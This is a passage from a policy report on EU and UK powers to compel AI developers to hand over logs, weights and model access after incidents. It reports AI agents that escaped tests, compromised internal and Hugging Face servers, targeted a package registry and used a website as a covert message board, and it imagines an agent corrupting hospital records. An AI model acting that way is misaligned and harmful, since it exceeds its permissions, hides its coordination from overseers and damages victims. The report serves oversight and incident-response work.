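The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit, which again has no minimum. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a provider could not comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

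METR had much less access in August. An evaluator with employee-level access could have searched for the datasets instead of relying on OpenAI to assemble them. It is less clear whether the Commission could have made OpenAI restore the encrypted main model. Such an order would have been safer if the evaluators had worked on OpenAI's premises.

Article 92 concerns access to a model, so an evaluator on the company's servers would not automatically be entitled to read every log there. The company could object that staff messages or another model's transcripts were irrelevant to the evaluation. Officials who want those records should send an Article 91 request at the same time.

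The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that would record the evaluators' access, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. A developer that could see the test questions could train its model to pass them, or at least prepare its explanations. But on machines involved in an incident, investigators need a record of what they themselves changed, because without one the company could later blame them for a missing file. The Commission should keep its own log and give a sealed copy to somebody independent.

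Finding independent experts may take longer than getting access. The Commission can appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly, or choose from a standing list if it has set one up. Otherwise it normally has to invite applications or run a procurement. It must consider each expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreement with OpenAI would count against its appointment until the summer of 2027, but would not automatically rule it out. Experts with more experience inside AI companies are more likely to have contracts that count against them.

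The AI Office has few people of its own for this work. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that the office had about 140 staff, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

### Deadlines for evidence and deadlines before a fine

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send preliminary findings, a formal statement of what it thinks the company did wrong. The company has at least 21 days to respond. This minimum does not apply to requests for logs or access, which officials can make before opening formal proceedings.

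Some smaller rules could delay the evidence, however. Time limits start on the working day after the event that triggers them. If the rules had applied in July, a one-day deadline in a request sent on Friday the 17th would have started to run on Monday the 20th, the day OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. The Commission could perhaps avoid this by setting the deadline as a date and hour instead of a number of days. A company can also request an extension before the deadline passes. The Commission must then consider whether the company's reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm the investigation.

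Documents count as received on the day the Commission acknowledges them, unless a file is unusable or contains "viruses, malware or other threats". This rule suits ordinary paperwork, but a disk image from a hacked server may well contain malware, and the transcripts of a hacking agent may contain working attack code. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it. During an incident, officials should arrange a secure way to receive dangerous files before the first one arrives.

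The regulation also covers real-time sharing through a programming interface, which the Commission could use to follow an incident as new logs came in. The Commission decides the method and duration, and may first invite the company to suggest alternatives. Because the rule describes how such sharing works, a company could argue that it does not create a separate right to a live feed.

Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider for ignoring a request, refusing access, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. Negligence is enough for a fine, so it would matter less that a company had meant to disclose the missing facts, as Cruise had.

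A fine would take a long time to impose. Suppose a company ignores a five-day deadline, the Commission takes two weeks to write its findings, the company gets the minimum 21 days, and officials take two more weeks to decide. The fine would come 54 days after the request, which is optimistic for a large institution. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would follow an unanswered request with a second one before considering a fine, so the process would probably take longer.

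Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines. It also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow for each day a company refuses, but only in its rules for setting the amount. A company could therefore dispute a daily penalty, the kind of sanction that made Twitter comply within days in 2023.

### Deadlines for reporting a serious incident

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act gives them no deadline in days. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, have fixed deadlines: 15 days in general, ten after a death, and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that the main requirements for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

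The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, fills this gap. Its deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the loss of weights | 5 days |
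| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It also keeps its records of the incident for at least five years. A developer that has not signed must show that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

Under the five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the attack on Hugging Face, and it reported early. A Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to a report on Euronext's website. A report about the internal server that OpenAI's agents compromised on 5 July would have been more valuable. If staff understood that day that a model was responsible, and if the compromise counted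 as serious, that report would have been due by 10 July, a day before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems.

It is hard to tell which incidents developers must report. The Act's definition requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, while the Code adds cybersecurity breaches. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

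OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly. In September independent researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. Nor had OpenAI filed one about the German-language website that its agents used as a message board. The company said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI was right, there may have been nothing to report, but the Commission had to rely on the company's own view of the evidence, which is a good reason to ask for the logs.

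### The requests of August and October

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives that date and the document's title, "Simple request for information". On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the requests had gone out that week.

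In EU competition law, a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a "simple" request for information but not for failing to answer it. To compel an answer, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision. The AI Act makes no such distinction for information requests, but the word "simple" in the title and the two-step process that Euractiv describes suggest that officials are following the practice in competition law.

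*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the questions were about copyright. A smaller group of companies, including developers of the most advanced models, had to explain how they stopped people or AI from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models in use. These questions were about general practice, so the answers would not necessarily include what OpenAI's agents had done in July.

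Reports differ on what happened next, but the evidence best fits two rounds of questions, with those about the incidents in the second. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission wrote to both companies in October, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November summarises a report that the Commission had asked both companies for "additional information", including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions overlap so much with those in Bloomberg's report that they were probably from the October round, reported late.

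It is less certain that OpenAI and Anthropic were in the August round. Virkkunen said then that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had named both as recipients, along with several Chinese companies, but did not give the date of each request. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient.

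| Date (2026) | Days after OpenAI's notice | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August | 12 | The Commission's powers take effect |
| 24 August | 34 | First formal requests, on security and other general practices |
| October | 72–102 | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches |
| 4 December | 136 | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January |

In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not yet used its power to evaluate a model in either case. The Commission had access to expert advice, having called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

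The Act required almost none of this delay. The Commission could have sent four questions about the July incident on Monday 3 August, its first working day with the powers. It waited at least 59 more days, and its questions arrived at about the same time as California's subpoena. Officials had voluntary documents to read in the meantime, and a small office was dealing with copyright questions to more than 30 companies. But the Commission can send a company a short compulsory request while still in dialogue with it.

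### Does the research exemption cover agents that escape a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing their models when the agents attacked outside organisations. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

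Lawyers who think the Act does not cover the July test can rely on its plain wording. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. On this view, the model was not yet a general-purpose model in the Act's sense, and the test remained an excluded activity even after the agents reached the internet. Lawmakers wrote the exemption so that companies could experiment without a regulator's involvement, and regulators should want companies to test for dangerous abilities.

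The Commission's side can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Commission guidelines from 2025 also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and count later versions from the same run as the same model. If the unreleased model shared a training run with one already on sale, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had been testing a new version of a regulated product.

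The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach the real world, but this argument is weaker because the Act uses the phrase to mean planned trials outside a laboratory.

The answer may differ from model to model. GPT-5.6 Sol had been released, so later tests of it fall outside the exemption, and the Commission can ask for those transcripts with some confidence. For the research model, the answer probably depends on its relationship to OpenAI's commercial models, which only OpenAI's training records can show. The Commission therefore has good reason to demand information, even if it might eventually lose a dispute over a fine. If a company cited the exemption to refuse, officials would have to take its word for the facts that determine whether the exemption applies.

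Both companies replied, so the dispute has not yet stopped the Commission from getting information. It may matter more in a future incident. If a model escapes before release, its developer could decline to report the escape, and the AI Office might not hear about it from anyone else.

### Other EU powers over platforms, networks and banks' suppliers

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. It lets the Commission investigate the largest ones, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, by demanding information, interviewing people who consent, inspecting premises and ordering companies to keep documents. A company that doesn't comply with a formal decision can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about $2.7 million a day if its annual turnover is $20 billion.

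In January 2026 the Commission used its power to order companies to preserve records, after people had used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of women and children. On 8 January it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, extending an earlier order about X's algorithms. It was right to do this before it opened a formal investigation on 26 January. The AI Act would be more useful in an incident if it included an equally clear power to order preservation.

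But the Commission could use the Digital Services Act only because X is a very large platform and Grok is part of it. The law would not have covered a research cluster with no users, even at a company that also runs a large platform.

The NIS2 Directive has the shortest general deadline. Companies in listed sectors, including cloud computing and data centres, must send a national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. In that warning, they only have to say whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. National authorities can then demand documents and inspect premises.

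AI development is not a listed sector, but a developer that sells computing services might qualify as a cloud provider. Hugging Face may also qualify because it hosts models and data for customers. If it did qualify, and the intrusion was significant enough, its warning would have been due by 14 July, two days before it told the public. Like a CIRCIA report, the warning would have come from the victim and would not have named OpenAI.

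Banks and insurers have their own law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. DORA also lets European financial supervisors examine technology suppliers that they designate as critical, by requesting records, questioning staff and inspecting premises. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

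The supervisors might therefore get records from the cloud company that hosted a bank's AI agent, but they could not examine the agent's developer in the same way. A supplier that refuses faces a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover per day for up to six months. The supervisors must wait at least 30 days before imposing the penalty, so it is of little use in the first week of an incident.

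### Evidence and staff in the United States

The Commission can demand information from an American company wherever the company stores it. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who can receive the request and must cooperate with it. If the company refuses, officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas to get the logs, and the AI Act gives them no power to search a provider's premises even in Europe.

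The Commission cannot compel an engineer in San Francisco to explain why a test continued after an alert. Article 91 obliges the company to answer, which it usually does in writing and with lawyers' help. Staff can come forward voluntarily, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers. However, EU rules against retaliation may not protect someone employed under Californian law.

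American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments, so the Commission would have to recover a fine from the company's assets in Europe. It has more leverage over a developer with many European customers, because it can also restrict the sale of a model. These measures would have little effect on a developer that sold nothing in the EU, which would probably not be a provider under the Act.

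The Stored Communications Act can also hinder Commission requests for customers' conversations. Politics may be a bigger obstacle. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country over the EU's regulation of online platforms. A developer resisting a request could ask the US government for support, and the Commission might hesitate to press a demand that could start a trade dispute.

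DORA, unusually, has a rule for inspections abroad. Supervisors can visit a supplier's premises outside the EU if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object. That would work with a cooperative company, but supervisors could not use it to inspect the premises of one that refuses. The Commission could ask American officials to use their own powers, but it would then depend on how quickly they acted and whether they could share what they found.

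## Information notices under UK law

No UK statute yet gives an authority a power specifically to demand information from frontier AI developers. Authorities have to rely on powers in laws on personal data, online platforms, essential services and finance. Some of these powers allow short deadlines. The data protection regulator, for example, can demand an answer within 24 hours. The power that applies depends mostly on what the AI system damaged, so an authority that has a strong power in one incident could have none in another.

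### No AI bill yet, but a clause in a cyber bill

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a statutory power to get access to models and the lack of any duty to report incidents. The committee wants measures including targeted legislation and a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

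The government has not committed to a dedicated AI bill. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". Four days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Business Quarter reported in December that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

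Ministers have instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they introduced in November 2025 to protect services such as hospitals, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October 2026 to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent similar ones. Smith (2026) opposes the amendment in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, and interprets it as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests.

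If that reading is right, the clause would be Britain's first information power aimed at AI developers. It would not be usable as soon as the Bill became law, because the government plans to consult industry and then set the details in secondary legislation.

### What the AI Security Institute can get by asking

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests advanced models with their developers' agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), says that ministers spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was by then testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But this access is not very secure, because the government had to negotiate to keep it. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with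 the British government, which covers sharing technical information, states that it is not legally binding.

In an incident, AISI could ask a developer which versions of a model were involved and whether any were still running. It could also ask for transcripts and for a chance to run the model under the conditions of the incident. If AISI had tested the model before release, it could compare the model's behaviour in those tests with its behaviour in the incident, which no other British authority could do. A developer would have some reason to agree to these requests, since AISI's staff might help it find the cause.

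The developer could also refuse, or provide a short summary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations respond to attacks, cannot compel answers.

These two bodies are central to the government's planning for incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could develop faster and spread wider than those governments are designed to handle. Narayan says the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong. For now, it would have to use the powers below to do so.

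| Notice | Who can receive it | Shortest lawful deadline | Maximum sanction | Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection information notice | Organisations that handle personal data; in an investigation, anyone | 24 hours if urgent, otherwise 28 days | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | First-tier Tribunal; a court can remove the urgency |
| Data protection assessment notice | Organisations that handle personal data | None if the regulator suspects a breach; 7 days in other urgent cases | The same | The same |
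| Ofcom information notice | Online platforms and search services; others who hold relevant information | None for ordinary requests | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue; prosecution | Judicial review; Upper Tribunal for a penalty |
| Network and Information Systems notice | Operators of essential services; some digital providers | None | £17 million | Judicial review; First-tier Tribunal for a penalty |
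| Financial regulators' notice | Suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical | A "reasonable" period | Public censure or limits on serving financial firms | Upper Tribunal for a sanction |

Where the law offers two maximum fines, the higher one applies.

### Personal data and the 24-hour notice

The Data Protection Act 2018 gives the widest of these powers to the data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO can send an information notice to any organisation that decides how to use personal data or processes it for someone else. When investigating a suspected breach of the law, it can send one to any person. Changes made in 2025 also let it ask for specific documents and call people in for interviews.

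A company normally has 28 days to appeal, and does not have to answer before then or while an appeal is pending. In an urgent case, the ICO can remove both protections by explaining the urgency in the notice. The company then has at least 24 hours to answer. It can ask a court to set the urgency aside, but the deadline stands unless the court agrees.

An assessment notice lets officials enter premises, inspect equipment, copy documents and watch how a company processes data. If the ICO suspects a breach and gives reasons for acting quickly, there is no minimum notice period, so officials could in principle arrive at a developer's London office the same day.

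Parliament strengthened these powers after the Cambridge Analytica affair. On 7 March 2018 the ICO demanded access to the political consultancy's records, and the company did not respond by the deadline. The ICO then had to apply for a warrant, which a judge granted on 23 March, 16 days after the demand. Newspapers had reported the planned search a few days earlier, so the company could have known it was coming. Parliament has since made it a crime to destroy or hide material to keep it from the ICO after the ICO has served a notice.

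For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $800 million, more than the European Commission could impose under the AI Act. The ICO can also ask a court to order the company to answer, and breaking that order would be contempt.

The main weakness of this power is that the ICO can ask only for what it reasonably needs to enforce data protection law. It would have good grounds to demand transcripts if agents stole customer records, but very weak grounds if they took over a server with no personal data on it. The ICO also enforces slowly against foreign companies. In May 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million. The company argued that British law did not apply to it, and the ICO did not win that point before the Upper Tribunal until October 2025.

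### Ofcom's notices and the managers who must answer them

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It can demand any information it needs for that work, including information that a company would have to generate, such as the results of a test. It can also require a company to let officials remotely watch its systems operate, but it must give seven days' notice. Ofcom usually sends the company a draft of an ordinary information notice for comment, but it can skip this step when time is short.

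A notice can require the company to name a senior manager who is able to make sure it complies. If the company commits an offence by not answering, that manager commits one too unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Companies and individuals can also be prosecuted for knowingly giving false information, destroying information Ofcom has asked for, or encrypting it so that officials cannot understand it. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

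A named manager is also useful in an incident because someone inside the company has a personal interest in finding the logs, and Ofcom knows whom to call.

Ofcom has an express power to order companies to keep data, but only for investigations into the death of a child. In other cases, it would have to send an information notice quickly and rely on the offence of destroying requested material.

The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom said in 2024 that a chatbot falls under the Act if users can share its results with others on the service, or if it searches several websites. A chatbot that did none of these things was not covered, but the government said in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even with that extension, an agent that hacks a company during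 an internal test is not providing an online service to anyone, so Ofcom could not have used the Act solely to investigate the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Four days to an answer from X

The Act applied more clearly to the sexualised images that people made with Grok in the winter of 2025–26, because X is plainly a service where users share content. Reports of the images multiplied around New Year.

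| Date (2026) | Days after first contact | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 January | 0 | Ofcom urgently contacts X and sets a deadline |
| 9 January | 4 | X replies by the deadline |
| 12 January | 7 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |

Four days is very fast compared with the other demands on AI companies in 2026. California subpoenaed OpenAI 71 days after the company's public notice, and the European Commission waited at least as long to ask about the breaches. Ofcom had several advantages. The harm was visible to anyone with an account, so Ofcom needed no help detecting or attributing it. Ofcom already supervised X and knew whom to contact, and it asked a narrow question about what X had done to protect users in Britain.

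Ofcom's public account describes its first contact with X as urgent, with a firm deadline, but does not call it a formal information notice, so X may not have been legally required to answer. But Ofcom could have sent a notice the same day and fined X for not responding, so X's answer was not the kind of voluntary cooperation that AISI depends on.

The reply also had a limited purpose. An explanation of a company's safeguards is enough for a regulator to decide whether to investigate, even without logs. Four days is therefore best read as the time to a first answer. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in February, by then through legally binding requests, and said the investigation could take months.

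Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because of the way the Act treats chatbots. The ICO could look at both X and the app, and on 3 February it opened investigations into X and xAI, Grok's developer, over their use of personal data. Each regulator's borrowed powers covered gaps in the other's in this case, mainly because the images showed real people.

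The foreign message board 4chan refused to comply with an information notice that Ofcom sent it on 14 April 2025. Ofcom fined it £20,000 on 13 October, 182 days later, plus £100 for each further day it refused, up to 60 days. 4chan declined to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court. A frontier developer with a London office and British customers has far more to lose than 4chan did, but enforcement this slow would be of little help during an incident.

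### Hospitals, data centres and suppliers to banks

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to operators of essential services, such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, and to larger cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces. An operator must report an incident within 72 hours of learning that it has significantly disrupted the service. The regulator can then demand information from the operator and inspect the operator's systems.

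These rules leave out most of the companies that essential services depend on. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for several London hospitals, led the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. The hospitals had duties under the Regulations, but Synnovis did not.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill that gap. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says it would extend regulation to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. Companies would have to send a first notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72. As introduced, the Bill also raised the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

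The Bill was in the Lords in October 2026. Smith wrote that 26 October would probably be Parliament's only real chance to scrutinise the AI clause, a fair complaint about such a broad power. Travers Smith notes that many of the reforms need secondary legislation first, so the new deadlines would take effect some time after the Bill passed.

Regulating data centres would give officials limited evidence about AI. A company that rents out floor space, power and cooling knows which customer has which machines and perhaps how much data they send, but it does not normally hold its customers' transcripts. A managed service provider is a more promising source because it often keeps logs of the systems it runs, but these logs would come from the victim's systems, not from the model.

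The rules on critical suppliers could apply to a developer directly. Smith argues that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. But a regulator has to designate the supplier first, after giving it a chance to object, and could hardly do that during an incident.

Under rules in force since January 2025, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can demand information from a "critical third party", a supplier to financial firms that the Treasury has designated. They can also commission an expert report on the supplier and appoint investigators, and the supplier must tell them about serious incidents as soon as practicable. These powers would suit an AI developer whose model many banks used, but a year after the rules began the Treasury had not designated any company. The regulators also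 cannot fine a designated supplier. They can censure it or restrict its work for financial firms, but a restriction might hurt the banks as much as the supplier.

### An agent abroad disrupts an English hospital

Suppose an agent running on an American developer's computers gets into an NHS trust's systems at 02:00 and corrupts the records of operations and appointments. The trust is not the developer's customer. Its staff discover the problem at 08:00 and start cancelling operations.

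Under the present rules, the trust has until 08:00 on Friday to report the disruption to the health department, which regulates NHS trusts in England for this purpose. It has the same 72 hours to tell the ICO, because losing access to patients' records counts as a personal data breach. Under the Bill, the trust would have to send the health department a first notification by 08:00 on Wednesday.

The department could send the trust an information notice on Tuesday and get its network logs the same day. If an IT contractor held some of the logs, the department would have to get them through the trust under current law, but could ask the contractor directly under the Bill. The logs might show which outside addresses the agent used and which passwords it had stolen, but would not show what it was trying to do.

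Suppose the developer is nevertheless identified by noon on Wednesday, which is optimistic given that attribution took about a week from Hugging Face's side in July. The health department cannot send it a notice, because the developer neither runs an essential service nor supplies one. Ofcom has no grounds for a notice either, since the attack did not involve an online platform.

That leaves the ICO, which can require information from anyone if it reasonably needs it to investigate a suspected breach, including the trust's own failure to protect its records. An urgent notice served at 18:00 on Wednesday could require an answer by 18:00 on Thursday, 64 hours after the agent got in. The notice should extend to the activity logs and transcripts that show which patient records the agent opened, copied or changed, and probably to those that show how it got in. The ICO would struggle to justify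 asking for weights or training records.

The developer would first object that the notice has no force in California. British courts presume that Parliament does not mean to regulate foreigners abroad unless the law indicates otherwise. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use a compulsory notice to obtain documents held overseas by KBR, an American engineering company with no fixed place of business in Britain. But in 2024 the Court of Appeal let the competition authority demand documents from BMW and Volkswagen in Germany, partly because cartel investigations would otherwise be easy to frustrate.

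The ICO could make the same argument about data protection. Its case would be stronger if the developer offered a chatbot in Britain, since the law expressly covers foreign companies that offer services to people there. The developer could reply that a test on its research computers is unrelated to that chatbot. Serving the notice on a London subsidiary would avoid the question of whether the law reaches a company abroad, but the subsidiary might truthfully say that it does not control logs in America.

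The ICO would not have even this power if the agent had shut down the hospital's ventilation, which could kill patients, without touching any personal data. The police could treat the attack as a crime, but the data access agreement between Britain and the United States would not cover a developer's own test records. The government would be left with only AISI's request for help.

### Would a dedicated power get more than cooperation does?

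Narayan told Parliament that Britain cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their technology. That view is hard to reconcile with a system in which the government can compel a developer to explain stolen patient records but not a failed ventilation system. A dedicated power would let officials demand information about an incident without first having to find personal data in it.

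Opponents worry about access to the models themselves. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, including for defence. In October, OpenAI's tools revealed a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used on 70% of websites. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

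Those figures are weak evidence about the effect of information notices. Britain reached 7% without a law on frontier AI, so something else must have caused those delays. The AI Act may partly explain the EU's higher figure, but most of its burden falls on companies before anything goes wrong. A duty to answer questions after an incident gives a developer little reason to hold back a product, whereas compulsory testing, which Smith believes the October clause would allow, gives it a stronger reason to do so.

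A stronger argument against compulsion is that cooperation produces better evidence. AISI can use models before release and talk to the people who built them. A company that receives a formal notice sends it to its lawyers and may hand over very little, as California alleges OpenAI did. If AISI became a regulator, engineers might stop speaking freely to its staff.

But cooperation is easiest to get before an incident, when a company wants its model tested and has nothing to hide. Afterwards it may face lawsuits, and its lawyers will advise it to say less. Even in METR's investigation of the July incident, which was unusually open, OpenAI chose the scope and withheld access to the main model. X's quick answer to Ofcom suggests that companies cooperate more readily when the authority asking could compel them.

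Britain could probably compel information from developers and keep their voluntary cooperation with AISI by leaving AISI out of enforcement and giving the power to another body. Parliament would have to limit how that body could use what developers had told AISI voluntarily, much as the American cyber reporting law protects what companies put in their reports. Otherwise developers would assume that the regulator could use anything they told AISI.

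A new statute would not remove the difficulty of reaching developers abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the best models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could at least state that the power applies abroad, which would settle the argument in the KBR case. It could also require any large developer that sells in Britain to name someone there who must receive and answer notices. Existing laws already include a 24-hour deadline and liability for a senior manager, so the statute would need few new kinds of provision.

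The government would also have to learn of the incident. The Cabinet Office says ministers are looking at how companies could report near misses, but it has not said whether developers would have to report near misses in their own test systems. If only hospitals and utilities had to report, the government would still first hear of an incident from the victim.

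## Moving, securing and analysing logs and weights

After a developer answers an information notice in full, whether willingly or because it lost in court, the authority still has to decide where the evidence should go, protect it there and find people who can analyse it. Logs will usually take longer to deal with than weights, because somebody has to understand them. Officials tend to worry most about weights, because they are large and a leak is irreversible.

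### Copies, visits and remote queries

An authority can take away copies of the logs and weights, inspect the originals on the company's premises, or query them through an interface. The speeds below are estimates for a company that cooperates.

| Form of access | Speed | Security | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies sent to the authority | Minutes or hours to send, often days to collect and redact | The authority must guard a second copy | Investigators can search freely, but only in what the company sent |
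| Inspection on the premises | Can start within a day or two, but stops when investigators go home | Nothing leaves the building, though the company can watch the search | Potentially everything, if investigators may search for themselves |
| Remote queries | Hours, once the company opens an account | The data stay put, but somebody could steal the account | Usually the lowest, because the company decides what the interface returns |

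Copying works best for logs, because investigators learn new names and addresses as they read. With their own copy, they can search again without telling the company what they have found.

Inspection is better for weights, but investigators often have to work on the company's machines. The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024) reports that newspapers' lawyers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data, and that the company's engineers then erased some of what the lawyers had gathered. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested. Whatever the cause, investigators should copy their own notes off the company's machines at the end of each day.

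Remote queries are the quickest way to test a model, but an investigator cannot easily tell whether they are querying the model involved in the incident. The company's safeguards can also hinder the analysis. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July transcripts, OpenAI's filters against hacking at first interfered, and OpenAI had to supply access without them. An authority that sends attack logs through an ordinary customer account should expect the same problem.

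The European Commission can demand all of these forms of access, including the weights. Most other authorities would have to negotiate which form they get, and they could reasonably ask for copies of the logs and an inspection of the model.

### Two terabytes in 27 minutes

The time to send a set of weights depends on the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model), the bytes used to store each one, and the speed of the connection:

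transfer time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Real connections rarely run at full speed, so an authority might double both figures.

The leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but a trillion parameters is a realistic scale. Kahn (2026) mentions in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Tencent's Hy4 Preview, which anyone can download, has 770 billion. A model five times as large as the trillion-parameter example would still take little more than two hours to transfer on the faster connection. Alabama's instruction to deliver everything on disc would also be workable, since the example's 2 terabytes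 would fit on one external hard drive or 426 DVDs.

The authority then needs hardware to run the model. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 2 terabytes of weights would need at least 15 of them, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. These could run one copy of the model and handle a modest number of simultaneous conversations. Few investigating agencies own such machines, and renting them from a cloud company would mean putting the weights on that company's computers.

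Weights also need software to run them. The developer's own software loads them, splits them between chips and turns their output into text, and public software may not work with an unreleased design. To re-enact an incident, investigators would need the program that let the model act as an agent, its tools and instructions, and a replica of the network it was on. In July the agents found one another through a shared server for software packages. On a machine without that server, the same model could not have repeated what they did.

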